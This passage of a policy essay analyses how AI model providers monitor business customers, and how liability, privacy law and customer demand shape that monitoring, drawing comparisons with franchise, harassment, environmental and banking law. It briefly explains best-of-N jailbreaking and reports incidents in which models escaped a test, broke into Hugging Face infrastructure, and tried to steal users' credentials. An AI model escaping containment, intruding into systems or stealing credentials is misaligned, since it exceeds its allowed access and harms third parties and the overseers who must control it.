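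Many businesses instead buy access through a cloud company, which then does much of the monitoring. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models without giving OpenAI the prompts or answers. When Microsoft's software detects signs of repeated abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's conversations for an AI model to review, and Microsoft employees read some of them if necessary. Google Cloud runs classifiers on most of Google's own models and may log prompts when something looks suspicious. Its staff may then ask the customer to explain.

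Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reviews conversations with Anthropic's Fable models itself and doesn't pass them on to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS may email customers about suspected violations and suspend those that don't reply, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

| Seller and models | What it normally keeps | Who reviews it | Who can avoid this |
|---|---|---|---|
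| OpenAI, API | Logs that may include conversations, up to 30 days | Software, and sometimes staff | Approved customers |
| Anthropic, Fable models | All conversations, at least 30 days | Software, then approved staff for flagged content | Eligible customers, for a limited time |
| AWS, Fable models | All conversations, up to 30 days | Software, then AWS staff for flagged content | Customers eligible under Anthropic's programme |
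| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Software, then staff | Customers with a master agreement instead of the online terms |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models | A sample of suspicious conversations | An AI model, then staff | Approved customers |

Model providers check customers' identities mainly for their riskiest products. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved partners, and it has a verification programme for customers who want to use some other Claude models for cybersecurity work. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on some of the accounts they ban. These reports show that the companies catch some misuse, but not how much they miss, because they choose which cases to describe.

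The companies document when an employee may read a flagged conversation, but not how often employees do so. A provider could follow all of these rules and still leave many flagged conversations unread.

### Anthropic's thirty-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who had zero retention for other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Software that checks each request separately and then discards it may miss the pattern.

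In an August risk report, Anthropic warned that the rule posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The next week, OpenAI previewed its own system for finding such patterns without ending zero retention.

In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scans them for misuse. The company consulted more than 100 customers, including large US banks, and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the system was ready.

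Anthropic also gave up access to conversations on Amazon's Bedrock service. In June, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let Amazon send their conversations to Anthropic for retention and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November, Amazon did the human review itself and no longer shared conversations with any model provider.

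The position on Google's cloud is less clear. Google Cloud tells customers they must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic tells them the data stays in Google's cloud. This may be because Google Cloud offers two versions of the service, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* treats them differently.

Anthropic chose to learn more about its customers at some commercial risk, then reversed part of that decision after customers objected and a rival offered them more privacy. This doesn't look like the behavior of a company that simply prefers not to know.

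A weakness of the new system is that Anthropic's software sends its flags to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do. That makes sense if a criminal has stolen a bank's login, but not if the customer is the problem, as with the health app, whose maker would receive forty warnings about its own product.

The app's maker probably wouldn't qualify for the temporary exemption, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits it mainly to customers' internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to those applications.

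### What Javadi and colleagues expected in 2020

Javadi and colleagues wrote when providers did far less of this monitoring. Besides high request rates and crowded images, they suggested that a face-recognition provider could look for customers who analyse many different faces. A customer who searches for the same face in images from many places may be tracking someone, and one whose images often contain placards may be screening protests. A provider could also compare each customer's use with its own past use or with that of other customers to find unanticipated kinds of misuse. Such signs would only justify a closer look, since a customer might have a good explanation.

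Researchers found only modest barriers to misuse at the time. Microsoft limited how fast customers could send requests to its face service. Amazon's service wouldn't detect more than 100 faces in an image, though it wasn't clear that the limit was meant to prevent surveillance.

Providers now do much more than count requests, because classifiers and language models can check the content of conversations. The Digital Services Act has also changed European law, so the "play dumb" warning applies less to the hosts it covers.

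The large providers monitor by default, so the warning that liability would lead them to avoid looking hasn't come true in its simplest form. But a provider that lets its customers hold the logs and the encryption keys has arranged not to know the details of what they do. From outside, this can look a lot like deliberate ignorance, even if the provider did it to keep a bank as a customer.

### From processor to controller

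Their concern about data protection still applies. The General Data Protection Regulation distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Anthropic calls itself a processor for its own API. When the woman with epilepsy asks about her tablets, the app's maker is the controller, and the provider processes her question to answer it.

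If the provider then scans her question to enforce its own usage policy, it has decided for itself why and how to use the data. Javadi and colleagues therefore regard it as a probable controller for the scanning, even if it remains a processor for everything else. As a controller, it would need its own legal basis for the scanning and would have to tell people about it, including those who have never heard of the provider.

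The health app makes this harder because almost every conversation on it contains health data, so nearly every user would probably have to consent explicitly. The deployer could collect that consent for the provider when users sign up, but the provider would depend on a six-person company to do this properly, and some users would refuse. Providers also can't easily separate sensitive conversations from the rest without scanning them, so Javadi and colleagues suggest they may have to treat large amounts of data as sensitive.

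The one exception they identified is for processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest. Providers might be able to rely on it if a law required them to monitor and included safeguards for the people concerned. The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly meet those conditions. It requires providers of the most capable models to keep track of serious incidents, but it doesn't go as far as requiring them to read customers' conversations.

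A provider might also avoid becoming a controller if the customer ordered the monitoring and received the results. The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 come closer to this arrangement. OpenAI has a weaker argument that it is not a controller, though, because it can still use the alerts to enforce its own policies.

The legal risk evidently hasn't stopped providers from monitoring in Europe. At Microsoft, for instance, employees based in the European Economic Area review flagged conversations from models deployed there. This keeps the review in Europe but doesn't settle the question of consent.

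### California's wiretap cases

The California Invasion of Privacy Act, which dates from the age of telephone taps, creates a different risk. It prohibits outsiders from secretly listening in on conversations but exempts the people taking part. Claimants can recover at least $5,000 per violation without proving actual loss, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) explains.

When a business uses another company's software to handle its calls, courts have to decide whether the software company is an outsider. Some judges treat the software company as an extension of the business unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. Others treat it as an outsider if it is capable of using them that way, even if it never has.

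The second approach prevailed in *Ambriz v. Google*, about Google software that talks to callers or helps a company's human agents. Google argued that it was only serving Home Depot, GoDaddy and Hulu, and that nobody had alleged that it used the calls for itself. In February 2025 Judge Rita Lin, who also decided the Workday case, let the claim proceed. According to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*, she inferred from Google's terms of service that the company had the "technological capability" to use the data. In *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen warned other suppliers of customer-service AI about the ruling.

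In August 2025 the same federal court also allowed a claim against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant had handled a woman's call to Domino's (Wilson Sonsini (2025)). In November a federal court in San Diego took the same approach to Invoca, which analyses calls for businesses. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* notes that the claimants in that case alleged that Invoca could use the data and did (Farley and Saladrigas (2026)).

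Claimants have also lost in court. In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the shoe company Converse in a website chat case, partly because nobody had shown that the software supplier read the messages or tried to (Fisher Phillips). The same court later dismissed *Popa v. Microsoft* because routine website tracking hadn't caused the claimant any actual harm. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* contrasts *Popa* with *Ambriz*.

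In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a suit over RingCentral's software, which transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. According to Farley and Saladrigas, the court treated the analysis as part of the service RingCentral sold. The suit relied only on the federal wiretap statute, which exempts communications companies acting in the ordinary course of business, so the decision is little help to a company sued under California's law.

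Under the capability approach, as under the right-to-control test, a power that a company never uses can still count against it. A provider therefore gains little by choosing not to read the conversations, and more by making itself unable to read them, for example by deleting them immediately or letting the customer hold the only encryption keys.

Under the narrower approach, it matters whether the provider actually uses the conversations for its own purposes. A claimant could argue that checking them to enforce the provider's own policies is such a use. The cases so far concern customer-service software, not safety monitoring, so this question is still open.

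If 2,000 Californians had used the health app and a court awarded each of them $5,000, the awards would total $10 million, more than three times the cyclist's losses. The deployer could cheaply remove much of this risk by telling users about the provider's monitoring and getting their agreement before the first message.

### Reasons to look

Providers also have good reasons to monitor. Javadi and colleagues thought reputation was an important one, since a harmful app might carry a label naming the provider of its AI. Reputation matters less when the app doesn't name the provider, as is usual now. Security probably matters more. Anthropic reports attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of these attempts use stolen customer logins, and customers want protection from those too.

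The law adds some pressure to monitor customers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. If the health app ran on one of these models, the crash might qualify. But the provider can report the crash only if it finds out that the chatbot's advice contributed.

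*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the think tank Institute for Law and AI, finds several other gaps in the Act. Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and then applied it to the models inside them. The definition covers serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, so it would miss many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding. The Act also may not cover models that a company uses only internally.

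OpenAI's reporting illustrates the uncertainty. The company told the AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded a registry of software packages and some tried to steal users' credentials.

California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, has higher thresholds. According to LawAI, three of its four categories of reportable incident apply only if physical harm has already happened. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model only if the theft causes death or injury. The category for catastrophic risks requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic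 risk. The crash, which hurt two people, wouldn't fit any of the four categories.

Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But they decide how thorough those assessments are, so a developer can limit what the state learns by looking less carefully. To discourage wilful blindness, LawAI recommends that California require developers to report more kinds of incidents and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

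Both laws mainly address catastrophes and models that escape control, so a provider could probably comply without reviewing a single flag about prescription drugs.

### Liability, privacy, customers or cost?

The public evidence best supports the explanation that providers limit their monitoring because customers want them to. Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike its retention rule, and it changed course after they objected. The exemption for Google Cloud customers with master agreements also fits this explanation, since companies that negotiate their own contracts can ask for more privacy.

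Customers often want privacy because the law requires it. Anthropic's customers explained that they have to notify their own customers and update contracts when they add a company that stores their data. Some handle privileged legal files or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. Microsoft also recognises that some customers may not have the right to let Microsoft staff review their conversations. When a bank asks a provider not to retain its data, it may be doing so to meet its own legal duties, so customer demand and privacy law are partly the same explanation.

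Providers use software for most of the checking and have people read only a little because human review is expensive. But cost is a poor explanation for deleting the conversations, since text is cheap to store and providers could keep it without paying anyone to read it.

Liability is the hardest explanation to assess. Providers don't give it as a reason in their documents, but a company that avoided looking to protect itself in court would be unlikely to say so. OpenAI makes customers with reduced monitoring responsible for any moderation and reporting the law requires, which may be an attempt to shift liability or just a sensible division of work.

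Anthropic demands the most monitoring for the models that could do the most harm, which is the strongest evidence against liability being the main reason for limits on monitoring. If Anthropic mainly wanted to avoid incriminating knowledge, it would have limited monitoring of those models first. Liability could still influence less visible decisions, such as how many people to employ to review flags about health advice.

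To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare customers who differ in only one respect. If privacy law matters most, a provider should keep less data from a European hospital than from an American one of the same size. OpenAI requires customers who want their data stored outside the United States to get approval for a special retention arrangement. But those customers asked for regional storage, so they probably cared more about privacy to begin with.

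If providers limit monitoring mainly because customers want privacy, a small company that never asked for privacy should get full monitoring, including human review. If they limit it mainly because of cost, they should check more flags as AI reviewers get cheaper.

A court ruling would be the best test of whether liability discourages providers from looking. For example, Judge Corley's decision on whether the Tumbler Ridge suits can proceed will change how risky it seems for a company to have read a warning and done nothing. If she lets them proceed and providers then narrow their filters or open fewer flags, even for customers who never asked for privacy, liability is the likely reason. Researchers would need the number of flags each provider raised and opened before and after the ruling. Providers have those figures, and a claimant's lawyer may get them before any researcher does.

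## Which laws have rewarded firms for looking, and did they work?

Laws in other fields have already tried to encourage firms to look. Section 230 and Article 7 mostly keep a firm's search from being used against it, so a firm can still choose not to search. Australian franchise law and several American rules go further by rewarding firms that look or penalising those that don't.

### Australia's law on unpaid wages

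In the 2010s, investigations of Australian chains such as 7-Eleven found that many migrant workers were paid only half the minimum wage. Employers had often falsified their records to hide it. Parliament responded in 2017 by making franchisors responsible for some of their franchisees' underpayments, according to its publication *Coffee franchisor in a froth*.

*Bakers Delight Holdings Ltd v Fair Work Ombudsman* (Federal Court of Australia, 2025) sets out section 558B of Australia's Fair Work Act. A franchisor is liable if a franchisee breaks certain wage or record-keeping laws and the franchisor knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this or a similar breach would happen. The section covers only franchisors with "a significant degree of influence or control" over the franchisee's affairs. A franchisor is not liable if it took reasonable steps to prevent that kind of breach.

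In judging those steps, a court may consider the franchisor's size and resources, how much it could influence the franchisee, and whether it taught the franchisee about the law. It may also consider how the franchisor checked compliance and handled complaints, and whether its contracts encouraged franchisees to obey the law. In *Patterson*, by contrast, the California court counted Domino's lack of a procedure for harassment complaints in the company's favour.

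The law still depends on control, but a franchisor can't escape it just by giving up supervision of pay. The Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces the law, says in its *Guide to promoting workplace compliance in your franchise network* that a franchisor can be covered even if its influence doesn't extend to employment practices. The guide's example of a firm outside the law is a tyre maker that licenses its brand to repair shops and lets them run their businesses as they like. A burger chain could copy that arrangement only by giving up most of the control that makes its restaurants a chain.

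In an essay on Doorey's *Guest Blog* (2017), Tess Hardy, a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne, expected the law as Parliament passed it to encourage "the right type of liability avoidance", with franchisors doing more to make franchisees obey the law. She accepted that a reasonableness standard is less certain and harder to administer than strict liability, but thought it suited an industry with such varied firms. The law also has gaps, such as unfair dismissal, against which many franchise workers lack proper protection, as Hardy and Kelly found in *Unfair Dismissal in Franchise Networks* (2022).

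### The first two cases

The first penalty came in June 2024, against the coffee and cake chain 85 Degrees. Eight of its franchisees had underpaid their staff by a total of A$32,321 in 2019. *Fair Work Ombudsman v 85 Degrees Coffee Australia Pty Ltd* (Federal Court of Australia, 2024) recounts that the company had underpaid its own staff years earlier and promised the regulator that it would comply. Six audits in 2016 and 2017 found continuing breaches at its stores. The company had begun moving to franchising around 2015, and it modelled the franchise system on its existing way of operating.

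The franchisor also had the power to inspect franchisees' pay records, and it already monitored their sales, profits and stock. But it gave them no training in employment law. After the regulator reported breaches to it in April 2019, it waited more than five months to send franchisees links to guidance, and it left out one franchisee that was still breaking the law.

85 Degrees admitted liability, and the judge imposed A$1.44 million in penalties, about 45 times the underpayments. The company had already left the Australian market, so the penalties were mainly a warning to others. HWL Ebsworth, a law firm, quotes the judge as saying that franchisors must not "turn a blind eye" to breaches as an ordinary part of business.

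The company's inspection powers counted against it, as they might under the American right-to-control test. But the judge noted that the company would have had a defence if it had used those powers to prevent the breaches, whereas under the American test, using a power can make the franchisor's position worse.

The second case is harder because the franchisor did look. In February 2019, an audit commissioned by the bakery chain Bakers Delight found underpayments at three stores in Hobart. According to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Bakers Delight franchisor faces Court* (2023), the chain showed the franchisee the findings and asked it to fix the problems. The franchisee allegedly refused, and Bakers Delight did nothing more.

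The regulator alleges that 142 mostly young workers lost A$1.25 million between July 2017 and October 2020. It wants to hold Bakers Delight liable for A$642,162 of that, all of it lost after the audit. The franchisee has gone into liquidation, so the workers may have nobody else to collect from.

A franchisor reading this might decide never to commission an audit. Without one, the regulator would have to prove from other evidence that the franchisor should have known. That was easy with 85 Degrees because of its history, but it would be harder with a chain that had no record of breaches. In her speech *Reasonable Steps* (2018), Natalie James, who then headed the regulator, told franchisors that those in low-wage industries with many vulnerable workers who didn't check were "rolling the dice and they are loaded against you". If courts accept that the industry is a warning sign, avoiding audits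 won't help much.

An employer that failed to keep proper pay records normally has to disprove a claim of underpayment. In October 2025 the appeal judges in the Bakers Delight case held that the regulator could also use this rule to prove the franchisee's breach in its case against the franchisor. A franchisor therefore has a reason to check that its franchisees keep proper records.

According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, another law firm, the case was to go to trial on 21 November 2025. Bakers Delight disputes that it had enough influence over the franchisee for the law to apply. If it loses that argument, the court may have to decide whether asking a franchisee to obey the law and then giving up counts as taking reasonable steps, which Norton Rose Fulbright thinks is unlikely.

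Two cases can't show whether underpayment fell. James reported that 76 per cent of the Caltex franchisees her inspectors had audited were breaking the law, but the figure comes from a report published only five months after the new law took effect, so it is better used as a baseline than as evidence of what that law achieved.

The change is clearest in what lawyers recommend. Norton Rose Fulbright tells Australian franchisors to audit payrolls regularly, train franchisees and set up a way for workers to complain. Ho (2026), in *Bakers Delight v Fair Work Ombudsman*, also recommends continuous monitoring. American lawyers, by contrast, were recommending "complete detachment" from personnel questions. Franchisors in the two countries run similar businesses, so the difference in law probably explains much of the difference in advice.

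### The American defence to harassment claims

In 1998 the US Supreme Court created a similar defence for employers in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer is vicariously liable when a supervisor sexually harasses an employee. But if the supervisor didn't fire or demote the employee or take similar action against her, the employer can defend itself by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures or otherwise avoid the harm.

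Beth Faragher was a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton. The city had a harassment policy but hadn't distributed it to the beach staff or kept track of how their supervisors behaved, so the Court held that it couldn't use the defence.

Critics say later courts have been much easier to satisfy. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) studied about a thousand federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated policies and complaint procedures as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked. Most of those opinions predate the 1998 decisions, so the defence didn't start the trend, but it gave employers another reason to have such procedures.

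The second part of the defence creates a further problem, because an employer can benefit when a victim does not use its complaints procedure. The procedure's existence suggests that the employer took care, and the victim's silence may suggest that she was unreasonable. The employer also learns nothing that would oblige it to act. In 2016 a task force of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination claims, reported that about three in four people harassed at work never told a supervisor, manager or union representative.

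Dobbin and Kalev examined 805 companies over 32 years in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019). Harassment is hard to measure directly, so they counted women managers, on the theory that women often leave after being harassed. The number of women managers fell after companies introduced formal grievance procedures, and rose after companies trained managers to notice trouble and step in. Other things affect how many women become managers, but the result suggests that a court can't assume a standard procedure reduces harassment.

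### Environmental audits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rewards firms that report their own violations. Under its audit policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, the agency normally drops the punitive part of a fine if a firm meets nine conditions. These include finding the violation through a systematic and voluntary audit, disclosing it within 21 days and generally correcting it within 60. If a firm meets every condition except systematic discovery, the EPA normally cuts the punitive part by 75 per cent.

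The policy is less generous than it sounds. The EPA can still recover whatever the firm gained by breaking the law. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Neighbours harmed by the pollution can still sue.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) explains why it is hard to design a policy that rewards firms for looking for problems. A firm decides whether to look for a problem and then whether to fix what it finds. If regulators punish violations the firm knew about more heavily than those it didn't, the firm may not look. But if they simply go easier on known violations, the firm has less reason to fix them.

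Pfaff and Sanchirico propose basing the fine on how hard the firm looked for violations. Regulators often can't observe that effort, so the two suggest three substitutes: how the regulator discovered the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and what the firm did to correct it.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the typical violation firms reported themselves was more minor than those the EPA found, and more likely to concern paperwork. This is partly by design, since the EPA's policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. But firms may also have reported cheap problems and kept quiet about expensive ones.

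Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the EPA had recently taken enforcement action against them. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a defence for monitoring was worth little unless a firm that didn't monitor had a good chance of paying.

The most encouraging evidence is in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), which found that firms that reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had also shifted enforcement away from these firms, and the improvement suggests they were right to do so. The firms chose to report, though, so some may already have decided to improve.

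### Banks that report too much

Federal law requires American banks to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury, generally within 30 days. A customer can't successfully sue a bank for making such a report, although courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith to be protected. The reports are confidential, so a fraud victim suing the bank can't obtain them, but she can seek the ordinary account records.

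This removes most of the legal risk of reporting, but staying silent still carries a large risk. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Department of Justice, the bank had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored over about six years.

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) argues that banks will report barely suspicious transactions if they face heavy fines for missing a criminal and pay almost nothing for a useless report. Investigators then have trouble finding the serious cases. He suggests lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report.

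The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4 per cent of reports. The share of useful reports is probably higher, because the institute wants lighter rules and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Even so, banks file many reports that don't help investigators.

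Banks can also protect themselves by closing a customer's account, so that they don't have to explain later why they kept it open.

### Paying less, but always paying something

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) proposes making firms strictly liable for their employees' wrongs, so that a firm would pay something even if it had done everything right. It would pay much more if it had failed to monitor, report or cooperate. The basic payment discourages firms from expanding a harmful business, and the extra penalties give them a reason to look for misconduct.

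The earlier example shows how large the gap may have to be. Monitoring cost $4,000 and cut the chance of harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but raised the firm's chance of having to pay from 0.1 to 0.8. Let D₁ be what the firm pays if it monitored and D₀ what it pays if it didn't. The firm monitors when

4,000 + (0.01 × 0.8 × D₁) < 0.02 × 0.1 × D₀.

A monitoring firm pays only 80 per cent of the time, so D₁ has to be $1.25 million for the firm to bear the full expected cost of a $1 million harm. D₀ then has to exceed $7 million. If D₀ stays at $1 million, even a complete defence for monitoring isn't enough, as calculated earlier.

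Reporting works similarly. If the authorities would discover one in five unreported wrongs, a firm is better off reporting only if the penalty for staying silent is more than five times the penalty after a report.

Such large differences create problems of their own. Ordinary damages are limited to the victim's loss, so most of the $7 million would have to come from fines or punitive damages. A firm could also save $5.75 million per case by persuading a court that a useless programme was real monitoring.

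American sentencing rules for organisations use part of this approach by reducing fines for firms with effective compliance programmes. In *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), the US Sentencing Commission reported that only 11 of 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received that reduction. Firms with good programmes may avoid conviction altogether, so the figure doesn't prove the programmes are useless, but firms can hardly count on such a rare reduction.

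### Where the rules differ

| Rule | Must the firm look? | Can claimants use what it finds? | Who judges its efforts? | Can victims still collect from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 558B | No, but its defence may depend on it | Yes | A court | Yes, unless the defence succeeds |
| *Faragher* and *Ellerth* | No, but its defence may depend on it | Generally yes | A judge or jury | Not if the defence succeeds |
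| EPA audit policy | No | Generally yes | The EPA | Yes, under other laws |
| Bank reporting | Yes | Account records, but not the reports | Bank regulators | Only under other laws |
| Arlen and Kraakman | No, but it pays more if it doesn't | Yes | A court or regulator | Yes, if the basic payment goes to them |

Requiring firms to look prevents deliberate ignorance, but the experience of banks shows that it can replace too little reporting with too much. A voluntary rule avoids some of that waste, but it depends more on the threat firms face if they never look. That threat was real for a facility the EPA had just taken action against, and it is weaker for an Australian franchisor with a clean record.

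Keeping findings out of court makes it safer for firms to look for problems, but it can also deprive an injured person of their best evidence. The EPA's approach is a reasonable compromise because it reduces the fine without limiting the victim's claim. It is less reassuring to a firm that fears a lawsuit more than a fine.

A regulator that sees hundreds of firms can compare their efforts, whereas a jury sees one firm after something has gone wrong. But a regulator can also come to rely on what is easy to count, such as reports filed. Judges in the harassment cases relied on written policies in much the same way, and the victim gets nothing from the employer if the defence succeeds.

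## Which rule would reward model providers for monitoring?

Lawmakers who want model providers to monitor deployers have at least five options. They could stop courts from treating monitoring as control or knowledge, give a defence to providers that take reasonable steps, or protect providers that an outside body has certified. They could also make providers pay any damages a bankrupt deployer can't, or order them to monitor high-risk uses.

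The earlier example, in which monitoring costs $4,000 a year and halves a 2 per cent chance of $1 million of harm, allows a rough comparison of these options. The provider monitors only if q₀ is greater than 0.2 + 0.5q₁, where q₀ is its chance of having to pay for harm that occurs when it hasn't monitored, and q₁ is its chance when it has. The comparison starts from the rule that penalises supervision, where q₀ is 0.1 and q₁ is 0.8. The values below are guesses about how courts would apply each new rule, and different guesses could change the last column.

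| Rule | q₀ | q₁ | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring | Does the provider monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring never counts against the provider | 0.1 | 0.1 | $2,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Reasonable-steps defence | 0.6 | 0.2 | $12,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Certified safe harbour, other law unchanged | 0.1 | 0.05 | $2,000 | $4,500 plus audit fees | No |
| Residual liability, halved for good monitoring | 0.5 | 0.45 | $10,000 | $8,500 | Yes |
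| Duty to monitor, other law unchanged | 0.1 | 0.8 | $2,000 plus expected fines | $12,000 | Only if expected fines exceed $10,000 |

### Not counting monitoring against the provider

Under the mildest reform, a provider that read its customers' conversations would be no more likely to lose in court than one that didn't. That would lower q₁ from 0.8 to 0.1. The provider still wouldn't monitor, because it would spend $4,000 to save $1,000 in liability. But the net cost of monitoring would fall from $10,000 a year to $3,000, which could persuade a provider that also cares about security or its reputation to monitor.

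Such a rule is hard to draft. If monitoring never counts as knowledge, the forty flagged conversations might be useless as evidence even if an employee had read them all and done nothing. A narrower rule, like Europe's Article 7, protects a provider for searching but not for failing to act on what it finds. That is fairer to the cyclist but restores part of the penalty for monitoring. If the narrower rule left q₁ at 0.3, monitoring would raise the provider's expected liability from $2,000 to $3,000.

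The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a broad version of this protection. The law bans certain uses of AI, such as systems that intentionally encourage suicide or unlawfully discriminate. A firm isn't liable under it for a violation that it discovers through testing or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. The same applies to a violation it discovers through internal review, but only if the firm substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework. Reading deployers' conversations looks more like internal review than testing, so a provider would probably need to follow such a framework for this protection.

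The defence does not expressly require the firm to fix what it found. Read literally, it would protect a firm that learned of a violation from a complaint and carried on. Supporters could answer that most of the bans require intent, and a firm that looks for violations is unlikely to have intended them.

Another clause in the Texas law makes the defence nearly irrelevant to whether a provider monitors its deployers. A provider isn't liable when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, whether or not it was monitoring them, so q₀ and q₁ are both zero and monitoring only adds expense. The law wouldn't help the cyclist either, because only the attorney general can enforce it and careless advice about tablets isn't on the list of banned uses.

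### A defence for reasonable steps

Australia's rule for franchisors is a better model. Applied to AI, it would make a provider with significant influence over a deployer liable for harm that it knew about or should have expected, unless it had taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. A provider that did not monitor would have no defence, but the claimant would still have to prove that there were warning signs, so q₀ might be 0.6. The defence would usually succeed for a provider that monitored, so q₁ might be 0.2. Monitoring would then cut the provider's expected cost from $12,000 to $6,000.

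The obvious objection to the defence is that providers could adopt token programmes. A provider would prefer the useless $500 programme from the earlier example to real monitoring if the programme brought its chance of paying below 0.275. To prevent that, courts would have to reject the defence in at least 46 per cent of the cases that the provider would have lost with no programme. American judges might not have reached that rate in harassment cases, where they often accepted a written policy as proof of care. Supporters of the defence can reply that a provider's logs are better evidence than a written policy, because they let a court check how many flags employees opened, how long they took and what happened to the customer afterwards.

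Colorado law once included elements of a rule that would reward providers for monitoring. The state's 2024 AI act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and gave a defence to firms that found and corrected a violation while following a recognised risk framework. Developers also had to disclose known discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering them, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

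That act never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law dropped the duties of care and mostly requires documentation, notices and human review when automated tools influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or health care.

The new text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives providers some reasons not to monitor their customers. A company that makes a component isn't a "developer" if someone builds it into a covered tool without the company's "actual knowledge". A developer's duties can also begin when it becomes aware that customers are using its tool for decisions the law covers. A general chat tool is exempt if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them, whether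 or not anyone checks that customers obey the policy. A firm that knowingly breaks the law can lose the 60 days it would otherwise have to fix the violation.

The law's supporters can fairly reply that a developer can't document uses it has never heard of. The duties are also light, so a provider would gain little by avoiding them. The law still discourages monitoring, though probably only slightly.

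*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed in late November that Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Enforcement may come later, because Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act and the attorney general agreed not to enforce that act or its replacement until after a ruling on xAI's request to block it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still on hold in October. The attorney general also plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, criticised this policy as too vague for businesses to plan around. The health chatbot would probably fall outside the law anyway, since telling a woman to halve her tablets isn't a decision about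 whether she gets health care.

### A safe harbour for certified firms

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to join would have to meet the private body's safety standards and pass an annual audit. In return, they would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball suggests monitoring for illicit requests as one of the safeguards.

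Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks a company that sells intelligence can't reasonably be liable for everything people do with it. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had harmed someone with Manus, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest target, even if it had little to do with the harm.

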